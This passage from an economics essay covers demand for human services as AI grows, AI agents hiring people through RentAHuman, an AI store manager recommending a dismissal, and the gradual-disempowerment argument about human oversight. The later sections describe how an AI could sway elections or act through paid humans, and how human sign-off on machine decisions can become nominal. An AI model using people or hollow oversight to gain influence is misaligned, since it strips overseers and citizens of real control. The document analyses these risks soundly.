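The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people accept one thing in place of another. If the price of human services rises 1 percent relative to that of automated goods, the quantity people buy falls about σ percent relative to that of automated goods. σ is close to zero for left and right shoes, because one is nearly useless without the other, and very high for two brands of petrol.

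In a competitive market, prices reflect how much people value one more unit of each thing. One unit of human services then costs M^(1/σ) units of automated goods, and the share of spending that goes to human services is

1 / (1 + M^((σ−1)/σ))

The table compares a σ of 0.5 with a σ of 2. Welfare starts at 1 in both cases.

| Automated goods (M) | Share spent on human services, σ = 0.5 | Welfare, σ = 0.5 | Share spent on human services, σ = 2 | Welfare, σ = 2 |
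|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.98 | 9% | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1.9998 | 1% | 2,550.25 |

When σ is 0.5, the welfare formula simplifies to 2M/(M + 1), which stays below 2 however many goods the machines make. Once goods are abundant, people gain little from having more of them and want more human services, which nobody can supply. This shortage almost stops welfare from growing and also gives workers nearly all the income.

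When σ is 2, welfare is (1 + √M)²/4, which grows without limit as M rises. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but they don't get poorer. At M = 100, a unit of human services buys 10 units of automated goods, up from 1 at the start, even though workers' share of income has fallen from a half to an eleventh.

If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at 50 percent and welfare is √M, which also grows without limit. So in this example human services can take almost all spending in the long run only if they also limit how high welfare can rise. This means human-only tasks can keep the labour share close to 100 percent only in a world where better machines barely make people better off.

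Nobody knows the real value of σ. Alex Imas, whose experiments with art prints are described earlier, told Patel that economists have no data on how demand responds to these prices. He suggests asking customers how much more they would pay for a service in which a person still does one particular part of the work.

### Imas and Trammell on what richer people will buy

Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. He thinks this sector includes many jobs in which machines do most of the tasks. For example, a doctor might leave the paperwork and diagnosis to AI, and patients might still pay more to hear the result from a person.

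His main evidence is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Lashkari is also one of the economists who replied to Restrepo.

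Rich households already spend this way. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also mentions Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer workers, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

Trammell agrees that human services could in principle take over the economy, even if people care only slightly about them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he gives an example in which welfare is

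u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of automated goods and L is the amount of human labour people consume. Automated goods can provide at most 10 units of welfare, and labour at most 1. If L is fixed at 1, labour receives about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. People run out of uses for more goods, so they end up spending nearly all their money on human services, even if they like them only mildly.

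But Trammell thinks this is unlikely, because people keep inventing new goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want, and will then spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. People bought cars and smartphones instead, which no number of horses could replace. AI could invent such products much faster, and then make them.

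Another of his examples is Coca-Cola, which is in a stronger position than individual workers because it can limit the supply of Coke to whatever amount earns the most. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent, because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

Demand for human services could also be lower because they take up customers' time. If automated entertainment became good enough, many people would rather spend the evening on that than go to a concert, even a free one. People could also spend their money on other things that stay scarce, such as land, or on contests such as wars and lawsuits, where each side wants more than its opponent has. Forethought also describes people who never tire of accumulating wealth. If they save more than everyone else, they could eventually own most of the wealth, and their tastes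 would shape what the economy produces.

Imas replies that he claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy and keep the labour share well above zero, not that the share will stay where it is. He points to billionaires today, who spend much of their money on handmade clothes, art and food prepared by people. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell answers that this is a poor guide to the future. He says that rich people in the Dark Ages also spent more than the poor on human performers, but although people are now hundreds of times richer, almost none of their spending goes to performers.

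Both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. The labour share has still fallen over recent decades, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. This supports Trammell on the direction of the labour share so far, but it doesn't show that the share will reach zero.

Trammell's focus on performers probably makes the human sector look too small. He puts wages in arts, entertainment and recreation at less than 0.6 percent of the US economy, whereas Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in areas such as education, care and hospitality. But Imas's figure probably makes the sector look too large. Most of these workers got their jobs when no machine could do the work, so the count doesn't measure how many customers would insist on a human if a machine did it equally well.

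### Acting through people

An AI that cannot vote, sign a contract or hold office can still affect what happens by advising, persuading or paying people who can. For example, an AI that gives convincing advice to a million voters could change the result of an election. Paying a juror for a verdict is a crime, but many errands an AI might pay for are legal.

In 2026 a company called RentAHuman set up a website through which AI agents can hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported in February that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, and that an agent helping to run a convention had noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. In its profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, the company mentions a laundromat managed by AI and predicts that AI will create more work for people. The company has a commercial interest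 in that prediction because its business is recruiting people.

So far, most of the customers seem to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected the public listings that searches returned on May 31 and found 779 requests for a worker to do something. Nearly half required physical action, such as going somewhere. The requester was labelled human in 676 of the requests and an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 appeared under only 20 names. The labels come from users or the platform, so they may be wrong. More than half of the 779 requests had already been cancelled. Of the two rival sites that YeckehZaare searched, one had a single listing and the other had none.

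These listings show that an AI without a body can ask people to act for it, but they don't show that many people do so. Semafor recalls an old warning from AI safety activists that an AI without a body could threaten humanity by paying people to work for it. The danger would depend on the task. A worker can refuse to do something obviously harmful, but someone asked to photograph a building may not know what the photograph is for.

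An AI can also have authority over people at work. Luna, an AI agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder.

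The case got a lot of attention for a single dismissal, and publicity may have been the aim. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs, the start-up behind it. The employee still lost a job after a recommendation by a system that had no legal power to dismiss anyone.

### Human participation as a check on power

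Paying or persuading people works only if they cooperate, and their ability to refuse may be one of the main things that keeps governments responsive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. For governments, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States depend on their citizens for taxes, work and soldiers.
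2. Rulers therefore have to keep citizens reasonably willing to cooperate, even in countries without free elections.
3. AI could replace most of what citizens contribute.
4. The state would then have much less reason to serve them, even if they kept the right to vote.

Something similar happens in states that live mainly on oil revenue. They depend less on taxing their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues say makes them less responsive to what citizens want. A dictator also needs thousands of soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle.

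In Restrepo's model, the same loss occurs in the economy. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss their work, so a general strike would achieve very little. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI companies could become rich enough to dominate politics.

Reserving roles for humans can limit a government's power, even if machines would perform those roles better. As long as a court needs human jurors, the state has to convince a group of citizens before it can punish someone, and jurors who think a law is cruel can refuse to convict. A machine might weigh the evidence better, but replacing jurors with a machine the government controlled would remove one of the ways citizens can refuse to go along with the government.

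However, a role that the law reserves for people is a weaker check than work that only people can do. A government that can't fight without soldiers has to listen to them whatever the law says, but it can stop needing jurors by changing the statute that requires them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that rules requiring human oversight will mostly be stopgaps. The more burdensome such rules are, the more companies and governments will want to get around them, and countries that keep them may fall behind countries that don't.

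Trammell expects the same outcome. He told Patel that rules reserving the work of judges, jurors and legislators for humans seem "transitional" to him, because a political system run by AI would eventually outcompete the alternatives if it were much more efficient. This assumes that efficient systems usually win, but an efficient system could fail if its citizens refused to accept it.

Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticising Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and they may do so long before machines can replace them. The American state laws against AI personhood are a small example. Jedlička is right that such reactions could change the course of events, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance,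 and they think competition will defeat it because those who refuse to use AI will lose ground to those who use it. Whether that happens depends partly on how many countries and companies can agree on limits, which neither argument settles.

### When a required signature is a real decision

A reserved role is also a weak check if the person in it only does what a machine recommends. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what is already in the law. An Albanian official who signed every contract that Diella recommended would be in a similar position, with the legal power to decide but no effect on which contracts were awarded.

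So a signature is a real decision only if the outcome depends on the signer's own judgment. Someone who checks carefully may still approve every recommendation of a very good machine, so counting refusals is a poor test. At Andon Market, the humans agreed with Luna about an employee who was late for most shifts, and many human managers would have done the same. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, says humans shaped the decision as well as carrying it out, which suggests they did more than sign. A clearer test would be whether they would have stopped an unfair dismissal.

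Organisations could run that test by planting mistakes. Suppose an agency slips 100 faulty recommendations into the ones its officials have to approve. Catching 90 would show that the officials' approval is a useful check, while catching only 3 would show that the machine is making the decisions.

Officials also need enough time to review each decision. Imagine 1,000 officials who each spend six hours a day reviewing decisions made by machines. If the machines make 36,000 decisions a day, each one gets ten minutes of attention. If they make 3.6 million, each gets six seconds, which is too short for a real review. The government would then have to slow the machines to the speed of its officials, accept signatures without review, or have officials examine a random 1 percent of the decisions for ten minutes each. Sampling would show how often the machines are wrong, but it would leave the other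 99 percent of decisions to them.

Time doesn't help an official who has no independent information. Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing an AI's decisions may require still more AI. If a minister has one system draft a law and another explain it, the minister sees only what the two systems show, and systems from the same company might leave out the same thing. The minister could also ask people the law would affect, or use a system from a company with no interest in the result.

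A refusal must also affect the outcome. No single official can stop a decision if the system sends it to one official after another until somebody signs, or if officials who refuse lose their jobs.

Real review can add mistakes, because people who overrule a good machine often make its decisions worse, as the probation officers in Huq's examples did. Reviewing a parking permit may not justify those extra mistakes, but when the order is to use force against protesters, they matter less than whether someone can refuse to carry it out.
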